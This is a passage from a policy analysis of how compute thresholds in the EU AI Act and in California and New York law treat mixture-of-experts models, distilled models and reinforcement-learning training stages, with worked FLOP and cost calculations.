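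Total and active parameter counts seem to affect different abilities. A model's total parameters hold facts, while its active parameters limit how much processing each token gets. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites a finding by Jelassi and colleagues that extra experts tend to improve memorisation more than reasoning. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a significant gap between the Pro and Flash models on knowledge tests and attributes it to Pro's larger parameter count. But Pro also has almost four times as many active parameters, so the comparison can't show which count matters more.

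Dense models aren't always better at reasoning, either. Tian and colleagues trained a sparse and a dense model to almost the same loss and compared them on dozens of benchmarks. The dense model scored much higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (48.0 against 35.7), but the sparse one scored higher on a test of multi-step logic (61.3 against 55.6) and on competition mathematics (29.8 against 23.7).

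### How large the saving is

For regulation, the more useful number is how much compute a dense model would need to match a sparse one. Tian and colleagues call this ratio efficiency leverage:

$$\text{EL} = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{sparse}}}\quad\text{at equal loss}$$

The researchers trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they varied the number of available experts from 2 to 256 but fixed the number and size of the experts that each token uses, so the computation per token stayed the same. The share of experts used for each token ranged from 100%, which is a dense model, down to 0.8%. They repeated this at training budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and tuned the training settings for each budget, because sparse models need different settings and more data than dense ones.

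At every budget, the model with the smallest share of active experts had the lowest loss. The saving grew with the budget. Expert size had a smaller effect, and a moderate size gave the best results.

The researchers fitted a formula to these runs. It predicted a compute saving of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts. They then tested the prediction on a larger pair of models trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model had 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and the dense one had 6.1 billion parameters. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the sparse model scored slightly higher on average across the benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0). The sparse run took about 5 × 10^21 operations by the 6ND formula, and the dense run took 3.7 × 10^22.

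This is good evidence of a large saving at that scale, but much weaker evidence about models near the legal thresholds. With the published coefficients, each tenfold increase in compute raises the saving by about a quarter for such a model, so a sevenfold saving at 10^22 would become roughly fourteenfold at 10^25. But 10^25 is more than 30,000 times the largest amount of compute in the fitted data, and nobody has published a matched pair of models trained with that much compute.

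Earlier studies also disagree with each other. Clark and colleagues (2022) found that the advantage of sparse models faded as models grew, while Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) found savings of more than tenfold. Tian and colleagues attribute the first result to a fixed data set, which left the sparse models undertrained. They attribute the second partly to a sparser design and less careful tuning.

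Experiments with very small models support the idea that the saving depends on scale. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), sparse models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens of training, but better after 4 billion. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts change only the constants of a scaling law and when they change its exponent. If they change only the constant a in the curve L(C) = E + aC^(−b), the saving is the same at every scale and regulators could use a single conversion factor. If they change the exponent b, as the Ant Group results imply, regulators would need a different factor for each compute budget.

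Hardware limits how sparse a model can usefully be. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of operations, loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest design in their range, which left 98.5% of parameters idle for any given token. But very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so a cluster completes fewer useful operations in the same number of days. When the researchers instead fixed the cluster and the training time, a less sparse model performed best, and designs with more than 96% of parameters idle could not finish the planned number of operations. DeepSeek-V3 leaves about 94% idle, Mistral Large 4 95% and V4-Pro 97%, so current models are already close to the limit in that example, though the limit would differ for a larger or faster cluster.

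The supply of data may set another limit, because sparse models do best with more text and developers who run short have to repeat it. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters, from about 80 million to 1 billion. It finds that the sparse models overfit more to repeated data, learning the particular text at the expense of general patterns.

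### What each kind of threshold would cover

A threshold based on total parameters would cover sparse models that were cheap to train. A threshold of 500 billion would cover DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama 3.1 405B, although Llama took more than eleven times as much compute to train. DeepSeek puts the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A total-parameter threshold would therefore not spare developers with small budgets the way compute thresholds do.

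A threshold based on active parameters would understate the capability of some mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro uses an eighth as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek reports that it outperforms all earlier open models on reasoning benchmarks. An active-parameter threshold would also not account for most of what a model has memorised, which makes it a poor choice if the concern is detailed knowledge of, for example, pathogens.

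Existing laws mostly avoid the choice between active and total parameters because they count operations. An exception is the billion-parameter mark in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters*, which could refer to either count. The Ant Group's sparse test model reaches that mark only if all 17.5 billion of its parameters are counted, since just 0.85 billion are active. The ambiguity matters little in practice because the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP, about 20 times the compute used to train that model.

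A compute threshold correctly measures the compute used in training, but it doesn't account for sparse models performing better than dense ones with the same compute. If a sparse model needs one-seventh as much compute to reach the same performance, one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, would match a dense model trained with 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Lowering the threshold to cover such sparse models would also cover much weaker dense models.

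It is less clear how far this departs from what the EU's legislators had in mind. They chose the 10^25 FLOP threshold with GPT-4 in view, and Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If that description is right, the threshold already allows for some of the saving, and only the improvement in sparse designs since 2023 is new.

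### Possible corrections

Regulators could convert a sparse model's training compute into its dense equivalent by multiplying it by the efficiency leverage. A factor of seven would raise DeepSeek-V3 from 3.3 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25. But the result would often depend on the factor used. V4-Flash would reach the threshold with a factor of four but not three, and the evidence for either factor at that scale is extrapolated. The developer would also have to disclose the number and size of the model's experts, and the regulator would have to define a standard dense model for comparison.

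Simpler conversions don't work well. The geometric mean of the active and total parameter counts is 6.7 billion for DeepSeekMoE, close to the 7 billion of the dense model it matched. For Ant Group's test model it is only 3.9 billion, but the dense model it matched had 6.1 billion. A regulator can use a dense equivalent to review whether a threshold is still appropriate, but it is too uncertain to decide whether a company has broken the law.

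Reporting both parameter counts is much easier, and DeepSeek already does it. With both counts and the number of training tokens, an outsider can check the declared compute and see how sparse the model is. The active count needs a definition, however. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. In DeepSeek-V3, the input table and the matching output table have 0.9 billion parameters each, so this choice can change the active count by up to 5%, well within the Commission's 30% margin. The greater weakness is that somebody still has to decide what combination of the two counts should bring a model under the law.

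The memory a model needs is easier to check from outside, at least for open-weight models. All the experts have to be available because the router may select any of them for the next token, so memory depends on the total parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1,250 gigabytes in 16-bit format. But a developer can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, but needs only about 800 gigabytes because it stores most of its experts in 4-bit format. A memory threshold would therefore have all the faults of a total-parameter threshold, and developers could also lower a model's memory requirement without retraining it.

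## Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student benefits from the compute that went into the teacher, but a count of the student's own training compute excludes it. For the student in the worked example below, the total ranges from 1.9 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on how much of the teacher's compute a rule includes.

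### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

In ordinary pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. If the text is "She poured the tea into a cup", the model learns only that "cup" was right. A larger teacher model might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 25% and "pot" 5%, which also shows that "mug" would have been a reasonable answer.

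The older form of distillation trains the student to match these probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, use this loss in their main experiments:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{a} p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a)$$

The sum is over every token a in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, but with p_T equal to 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others.

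In the other form, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as on any other text. This works even if the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid interface. The developer can also ask for material that is rare on the internet, such as long worked solutions, and discard wrong answers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that people now also use "distillation" for a third practice, in which a strong model judges the student's answers during reinforcement learning.

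Researchers have not agreed on why distillation works. One explanation is that the teacher's probabilities for the wrong tokens contain useful information, as in the example of the mug. Another is that the teacher's outputs are less noisy than raw text. Under either explanation, the student learns more from each token, so it can be stronger than its own training compute would suggest.

### The compute in a worked example

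Suppose a developer trains a teacher that has 400 billion active parameters, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then trains a dense student with 32 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and the teacher either supplies probabilities for all these tokens or writes them. Busbridge and colleagues divide the compute of distillation into three parts. With the usual approximations, they are:

$$C = \underbrace{6N_SD_S}_{\text{student's training}} + \underbrace{2N_TD_S}_{\text{teacher's passes}} + \underbrace{6N_TD_T}_{\text{teacher's training}}$$

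Training the student takes 1.9 × 10^24 operations, at six operations per parameter and token. The teacher runs only forward passes over the student's data, at two operations per parameter and token, which takes another 8 × 10^24. The total is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. Including the teacher's own training raises it to 2.1 × 10^26, more than twice the American threshold of 10^26.

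The teacher's forward passes take more compute than the student's training whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student. A sparse teacher therefore takes much less compute to run than a dense one of the same total size. A teacher with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, would use about 1 × 10^24 operations for its passes, bringing the total with the student's training to 2.9 × 10^24.

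Teachers that generate text usually process fewer tokens than in this example, because developers mix the text with ordinary data or train the student on it several times. If the teacher generated only 1 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, its forward passes would take 8 × 10^23 operations.

Busbridge and colleagues don't count the compute used to train the teacher when the teacher already exists or has other uses. They also don't count the compute for running the teacher when the developer stores its outputs for many students. This makes sense for a company planning its budget but is less helpful to a regulator, because the student is equally capable whether the developer trained the teacher last year or specifically to produce the student.

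### What the European rules count

Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, alongside pretraining and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines count the teacher's forward passes if the data is not public, but exclude the compute used to train the teacher. The student in the example therefore comes to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1% below the threshold. Another 100 billion tokens from the teacher would bring it to the threshold. The estimate also leaves out attention compute, so a careful count would probably put the student over.

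The guidelines do not specify whether a teacher's probabilities for existing text are "synthetic data". The compute used to produce them probably counts either way, because the general rule includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the exemption for teachers mentions only their training. It would also be odd if a developer could leave out 8 × 10^24 operations by having the teacher score existing text instead of generating new text.

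The provider must also count the compute used to generate text it rejects, which can greatly increase the total. If the developer in the worked example kept one token in ten, the teacher's passes would take 8 × 10^25 and the total would be 8.2 × 10^25, about eight times the threshold. However, the guidelines exclude failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the provider discards. A provider that rejects a whole batch could plausibly describe it as a failed experiment rather than as discarded data, and the guidelines do not explain how to distinguish the two.

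The guidelines also exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This is reasonable for a company that downloads text from the internet, but the exemption also covers a company that generated the text itself and can therefore identify it. If the developer in the example published all the text its teacher model generated, the student's count would fall from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^24.

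The student's starting parameters matter even more. Some developers build the student by cutting parts out of the teacher and then training what remains. Providers must count the compute used to train any parameters they incorporate, so they would have to add the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations to the total for a student made this way, but not for one of the same size and ability that started from random parameters.

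If a company distils its own model, the Commission might regard the student as a later version of the teacher. The student would then have systemic risk because the teacher does, whatever its own count. The guidelines treat any development of a model by the same provider after the large pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. The Commission seems unlikely to take this view in the worked example, since the student has its own pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens. This view is more plausible for a student that starts from part of the teacher.

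DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) goes further, interpreting the guidelines as requiring the compute count for a distilled or compressed model to include the original model's compute. This is clearly right for a compressed model, because its parameters are the original ones stored in fewer bits. But it contradicts the exemption for the teacher's training when the student is trained from scratch.

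### The American laws and New York's deleted clause

California's SB 53 does not mention teachers or synthetic data. It counts compute used to modify a preceding model, but making a student does not modify the teacher, so the teacher's training compute probably doesn't count. It is less clear whether the teacher's passes count, particularly in probability matching, where they can take place during the student's training run. Counting them would not matter in this example, because even 9.9 × 10^24 operations is only about a tenth of the American threshold.

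The student is therefore not a frontier model under California law, although its teacher is. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but it can release the student without one. The student may count as a frontier model if it starts from part of the teacher, since the developer has then arguably modified a preceding model.

The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. It also covered any model that a developer made from one of these by "knowledge distillation", if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

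The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The definition covered training on the larger model's probabilities or generated text. It excluded reinforcement learning with the larger model as a judge, and smaller models clearly weaker than the larger one. It also excluded models distilled from other distilled models, because the larger model had to meet the compute and cost tests itself.

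Counting the teacher's passes could decide whether the student in the example would have met the $5 million test. At 40% utilisation, the student's own training takes about 1.35 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That costs $2.7 million at $2 per GPU-hour, the price implied by DeepSeek's cost figures for V3. Including the teacher's passes raises the cost to about $14 million. The Act counted only compute for the "final training run", which arguably includes a teacher that runs alongside the student but not one that wrote the text months earlier. The price of chips also matters, because the Act used average published cloud prices, and at more than about $3.70 an hour the student's training alone would cost over $5 million.

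The duties in the RAISE Act's original text applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. In practice, the distillation clause would mainly have covered the smaller models of companies that were already training very large ones. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) criticised the clause as a trap for start-ups, giving the example of a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to comply with the whole Act. A company with $30 million could not have met the $100 million spending test.

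The March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause. The new definition in the New York State Senate's amended text has no provision on distillation, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms the removal. None of the three American state laws currently has a rule for distilled models, though New York's new AI office can recommend changes to the Act in yearly reports from 2028.

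### How much compute distillation saves

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites MiniLLM, a 2023 study in which the best distilled models matched models trained without a teacher while using 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. At that rate, the student in the worked example would be as capable as a model trained directly with 4.8 × 10^24 operations. It would need a 5.2-fold saving to match a model at the EU threshold and a 52-fold saving to match one at the American threshold. But the models in MiniLLM were small and are now old, so the 2.5-fold figure is mainly of historical interest.

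Busbridge and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and varied the size and training data of each. They used the results to fit a scaling law that predicts the student's loss.

Under the law, distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that point, ordinary training is as good or better, because the teacher's errors limit what the student can learn from its probabilities. When the compute used to train the teacher was included, ordinary training always produced a better model of the same size for the same total compute. Distillation saves compute by reusing a teacher that has already been trained, so a developer that trains a teacher for only one student saves none overall.

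The student's ability also depends on how good the teacher is, but not on how much compute the teacher used. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. If a total includes the teacher's compute, an inefficiently trained teacher therefore raises it without making the student more capable. But beyond a certain point, the student got worse as the teacher improved, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

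These results are a good reason not to add the teacher's training to the student's count. A total of 2.1 × 10^26 operations would suggest that the 32-billion-parameter student matches its teacher, and nothing in the study supports that. The results also make it doubtful that the student in the example gains much from probability matching. It trains on more than 300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in a run that balances size and data, and large amounts of data favour ordinary training. But the example is far outside the range of the experiments. In one of the main sets, the largest student runs took 3 × 10^21 operations, about 640 times fewer than this student's training.

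The study measures how well student models predict web text, but distillation has also produced striking recent results in reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models from other companies on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. One of them, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, the model scored 47.0%.

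This distillation took very little compute. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the student went through them three times, generating them and training on them would take only about 5 × 10^21 operations. Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10^24 to pretrain the base model, so the cumulative count rose by less than 0.2%. DeepSeek's comparison shows that a small amount of a teacher's text can improve a particular skill more than a much more laborious method did, with almost no effect on the count. The comparison can't be used to calculate how much compute distillation saves, because the two models ended with different scores.

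### Is a tenfold correction justified?

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to close what they see as a loophole. A law could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, which they put at up to a factor of ten. With a tenfold reduction, the EU threshold for such models would be 10^24 and the American one 10^25.

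The evidence for a factor of ten is weak because it comes largely from comparing the sizes of students and teachers. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher BERT, an early language model from Google, and Orca used a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT. But a small model trained without a teacher is also smaller than BERT. A correction requires an estimate of how much compute an equally capable model would have needed without a teacher, and these comparisons do not provide one.

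Pistillo and Villalobos also cite compute savings of about 10 times from "kickstarting", in which trained agents guide a new one through reinforcement learning, and of 10 to 15 times from a related method. Both results are for agents that learn tasks by trial and error, not for language models that learn from text. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

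A single correction factor also doesn't fit the better evidence well. For students trained by probability matching, the saving shrinks as their training grows, and eventually disappears. R1's students gained a lot in mathematics, but there is no reason to expect a similar gain in, say, knowledge of chemistry. A tenfold correction would be too high for students trained by probability matching, and might be too high or too low for R1's students, depending on the skill.

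The correction would also cover many ordinary models. A 32-billion-parameter model reaches 10^24 operations after training on 5.2 trillion tokens, a modest amount by current standards. Most developers now use some text generated by other models, so the law would need to set a minimum share of distilled data, which Pistillo and Villalobos do not propose. They argued that enforcement would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 operations by the end of 2024, but that number is now out of date.

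The table applies the different rules to the worked example, with a student that starts from random parameters.

| Rule | Figure that the rule uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, private data | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Just below 10^25 |
| EU guidelines, teacher's text published | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Below 10^25 |
| EU guidelines, one token in ten kept | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 1.9 or 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Below 10^26 |
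| Original RAISE Act | Compute cost of $2.7 million or $14 million, at $2 per GPU-hour | Unclear; the limit was $5 million |
| Teacher's training included | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Above both thresholds |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, teacher's status | Teacher's 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered in both the EU and the US |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, tenfold correction | 1.9 or 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Above the EU's corrected 10^24, below the American 10^25 |

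The tenfold correction would bring the student under the law in Europe but not in America, even with the teacher's passes included. A rule based on the teacher's status would cover the student in both places, but it would also cover a tiny model distilled from the same teacher.

### When another company owns the teacher

A developer that distils its own model has all the figures it needs to count the teacher's compute. If the teacher is another company's open-weight model, the developer can run it on its own chips and calculate the compute for those runs from the published number of active parameters. If the teacher is a closed model, the developer sees only the output text and doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has, how much hidden reasoning it produced before each answer, or how much compute went into training it.

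Such distillation is common. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sokhansanj sees no evidence that outsiders have obtained token probabilities from closed models, so outsiders are probably limited to training on the text these models generate.

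The European rules formally require the student's developer to count the teacher's passes here too, since the text is not public. The developer would have to guess how much compute they took, but the guess rarely matters. If all 16 million exchanges went to a single company, each with 10,000 tokens, and the teacher had a trillion active parameters, the passes would take 3.2 × 10^23 operations, about 3% of the EU threshold. Even this generous estimate is well within the 30% error that the Commission allows for a student near the threshold. For the passes of a 400-billion-parameter teacher to reach 8 × 10^24 operations, the developer would have to buy 10 trillion tokens, which would cost $50 million at a hypothetical price of $5 per million.

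The teacher's training compute is a much larger unknown, and any rule that adds it to the student's count would be unworkable for closed models. The student's developer can't calculate the figure, and the teacher's owner has no reason to give it to a competitor. A rule that depends only on whether the teacher is above a threshold needs much less information. The American state laws require developers to publish a report when they deploy a frontier model, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a developer could often find out whether its teacher is above the threshold without knowing the teacher's compute. New York's original clause came close to this approach, since it combined the teacher's status with the cost of the student's own training.

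Even that rule would depend on developers disclosing their use of another model's output. A company that obtained the output through fraudulent accounts is unlikely to disclose it, and a company that collects text from the internet may not know which model generated it. It is also uncertain how much a developer gains from another company's model. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges with Claude, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. Sokhansanj suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should test whether distillation actually improves dangerous capabilities. Such tests would also give legislators a better basis for correcting a size-based definition than the student model's size relative to its teacher.

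## Several training stages by one developer

The company that builds a large language model now usually trains it in four stages: pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European and Californian laws add up the operations from all four stages and weight them equally. But it isn't obvious which operations in reinforcement learning count as training, and an operation in reinforcement learning has often raised a model's abilities far more than one in pretraining.

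### What a developer computes at each stage

Pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token. Mid-training works the same way but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, such as code, textbooks and worked solutions. Developers often use this stage to teach the model to handle longer documents, which raises the share of compute that goes to attention.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. Developers usually train it to predict only the answer, but the model also processes the request, so every token in both takes the usual six operations per parameter. The stage uses little compute because it has few tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos put fine-tuning compute at typically less than 1% of pretraining compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

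Reinforcement learning starts from problems, with no text to imitate. The model writes several attempts at each problem, which takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter and token. A checker then scores the attempts, for example by running code against tests or by comparing the final answer with the right one. In a common version of the method, the program compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem:

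$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here r is an attempt's score. The program makes an attempt's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. This update requires a new forward and backward pass, which takes six operations per parameter per token. If all the attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers often drop such problems before the update.

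The compute for reinforcement learning is therefore roughly:

$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx (2 + 6f)\,N\,D_G$$

D_G is the number of tokens the model generates, and f is the share it then trains on. Generating the tokens takes 25% of the compute if the model trains on all of them, 40% if it trains on half, and 77% if it trains on a tenth.

The table shows a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters. During reinforcement learning, it makes 20 attempts at each of 75 million problems, using 20,000 tokens per attempt, and half the attempts lead to an update.

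| Stage | Tokens | Operations per parameter and token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60 trillion | 6 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Mid-training | 5 trillion | 6 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50 billion | 6 | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, writing attempts | 30 trillion | 2 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 15 trillion | 6 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Total | | | 1.08 × 10^26 |

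### Whether writing attempts is training

The model in the table is above the American threshold of 10^26 operations if the attempts are included. Without them, its total is 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A developer could also include only the attempts that led to an update, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, slightly above the threshold.

Providers should probably count the compute for all attempts in reinforcement learning, including those that never update the model. The European Commission's general rule for cumulative compute covers even synthetic data that the provider rejects, and an attempt in reinforcement learning is much like a piece of synthetic data. The rule is therefore broader than a narrow reading of "training", which would exclude forward passes because they don't change the parameters.

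SB 53 counts computing power for reinforcement learning without saying what that includes. Reinforcement learning requires the model to write attempts, so leaving out the computing power for them would strain the ordinary meaning of the term. Even attempts that don't lead to an update are hard to exclude, because the developer can't know which problems are too easy or too hard until the model has tried them. A developer in California would take a real risk by reporting 9.6 × 10^25 for this model.

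Scoring can also take a lot of compute. A program that checks a number uses almost none, but if a second model of the same size reads all 30 trillion tokens, that adds another 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission exempts the training of a separate reward model, but running one probably counts, as with a teacher model in distillation.

A 2025 essay by the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind criticised the exclusion of reward models. Developers may generate millions of responses to train a reward model, whose quality affects what the main model can learn. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay also mentions Kimi K2, whose developer used models to write entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rubrics. Existing rules do not clearly cover that work,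 although the Commission's general rule is probably broad enough to include it.

Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less reliable. A model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time reading parameters from memory, so utilisation is usually much lower than in pretraining. A regulator that applied a pretraining figure of 40% to all of a developer's GPU-hours would overestimate the total compute, and the error would grow with the share of GPU-hours spent generating attempts.

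### What an operation buys at each stage

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so it mattered little whether other kinds of training improved a model more per unit of compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 shows how that changed. Epoch AI believes, but isn't certain, that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with extra training that took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

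Epoch AI argues that using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Scaling laws support this, since with the exponent of 0.05 from early work on language models, 10% more compute removes only about half a percent of the loss that training can still reduce.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a similar, better-documented case. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3. That pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the total is about 4 × 10^24, well under the EU threshold.

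*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares the pretraining loss of several well-known models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
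| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the losses are comparable only within a company. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the original index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same pretraining loss, therefore equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

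Reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to it, but o3 also writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, which takes more compute each time the model is used. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and more inference compute all arrived within a few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. The gains were also uneven. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found none in the one based on a coding test called WeirdML. That test gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has mostly not targeted.

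Reinforcement learning also seems to add less as developers do more of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, so o3 may have used about ten times as much as o1. On that assumption, o1's reasoning training raised the score by 15.5 points, and a further nine times that amount of compute raised it by another 6.5. The comparison is crude, since OpenAI surely improved its methods too, but it suggests that the same amount of compute won't always add as many points as it did for o1.

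### How large reinforcement learning has become

Reinforcement learning compute that grows tenfold every three to five months grows at least 250-fold a year. Pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to make up most of the total soon. Reinforcement learning can't keep growing at that pace once it is the largest part of a run, because total training compute would have to grow just as fast.

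These estimates are from 2025, and outsiders have had little information to update them with. Kaplan did say that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from social media that this figure includes reinforcement learning, but the figure doesn't show how the compute was divided between the stages.

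The pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026 give indirect evidence of what each stage contributed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

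*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found a more even division among open-weight models. It covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the pretraining loss of their base models and fitted a line to predict each model's capability score from that loss and the model's release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. Because the study uses release dates rather than counts of training operations, it can't show whether the gain came from more post-training compute or better use of it. Ivanov also doubts that the result applies to closed models.

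*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This contradicts writers who took the rise of reasoning models as a sign that pretraining was reaching its limits, including Caputo (2025), who argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that scaling up pretraining might be reaching its limits. Caputo also argues that frontier AI laws rest largely on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs lead to more capable models.

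OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining has always been the main source of ability, and that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict text. Epoch AI partly agrees, saying that reasoning training works only on a strong base model. On this view, GPT-4.5's low loss showed potential that OpenAI had not yet drawn out, and the effects of the training stages multiply more than they add.

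It is hard to correct the count by giving reinforcement learning operations extra weight, because a weight that fitted o1 would be too high for a model that had already undergone a lot of reinforcement learning, and far too high for one with a weak base model. The unweighted sum understates the contribution of reinforcement learning to models like o1 and R1-Zero, but it is simple to calculate.

### Model expansion

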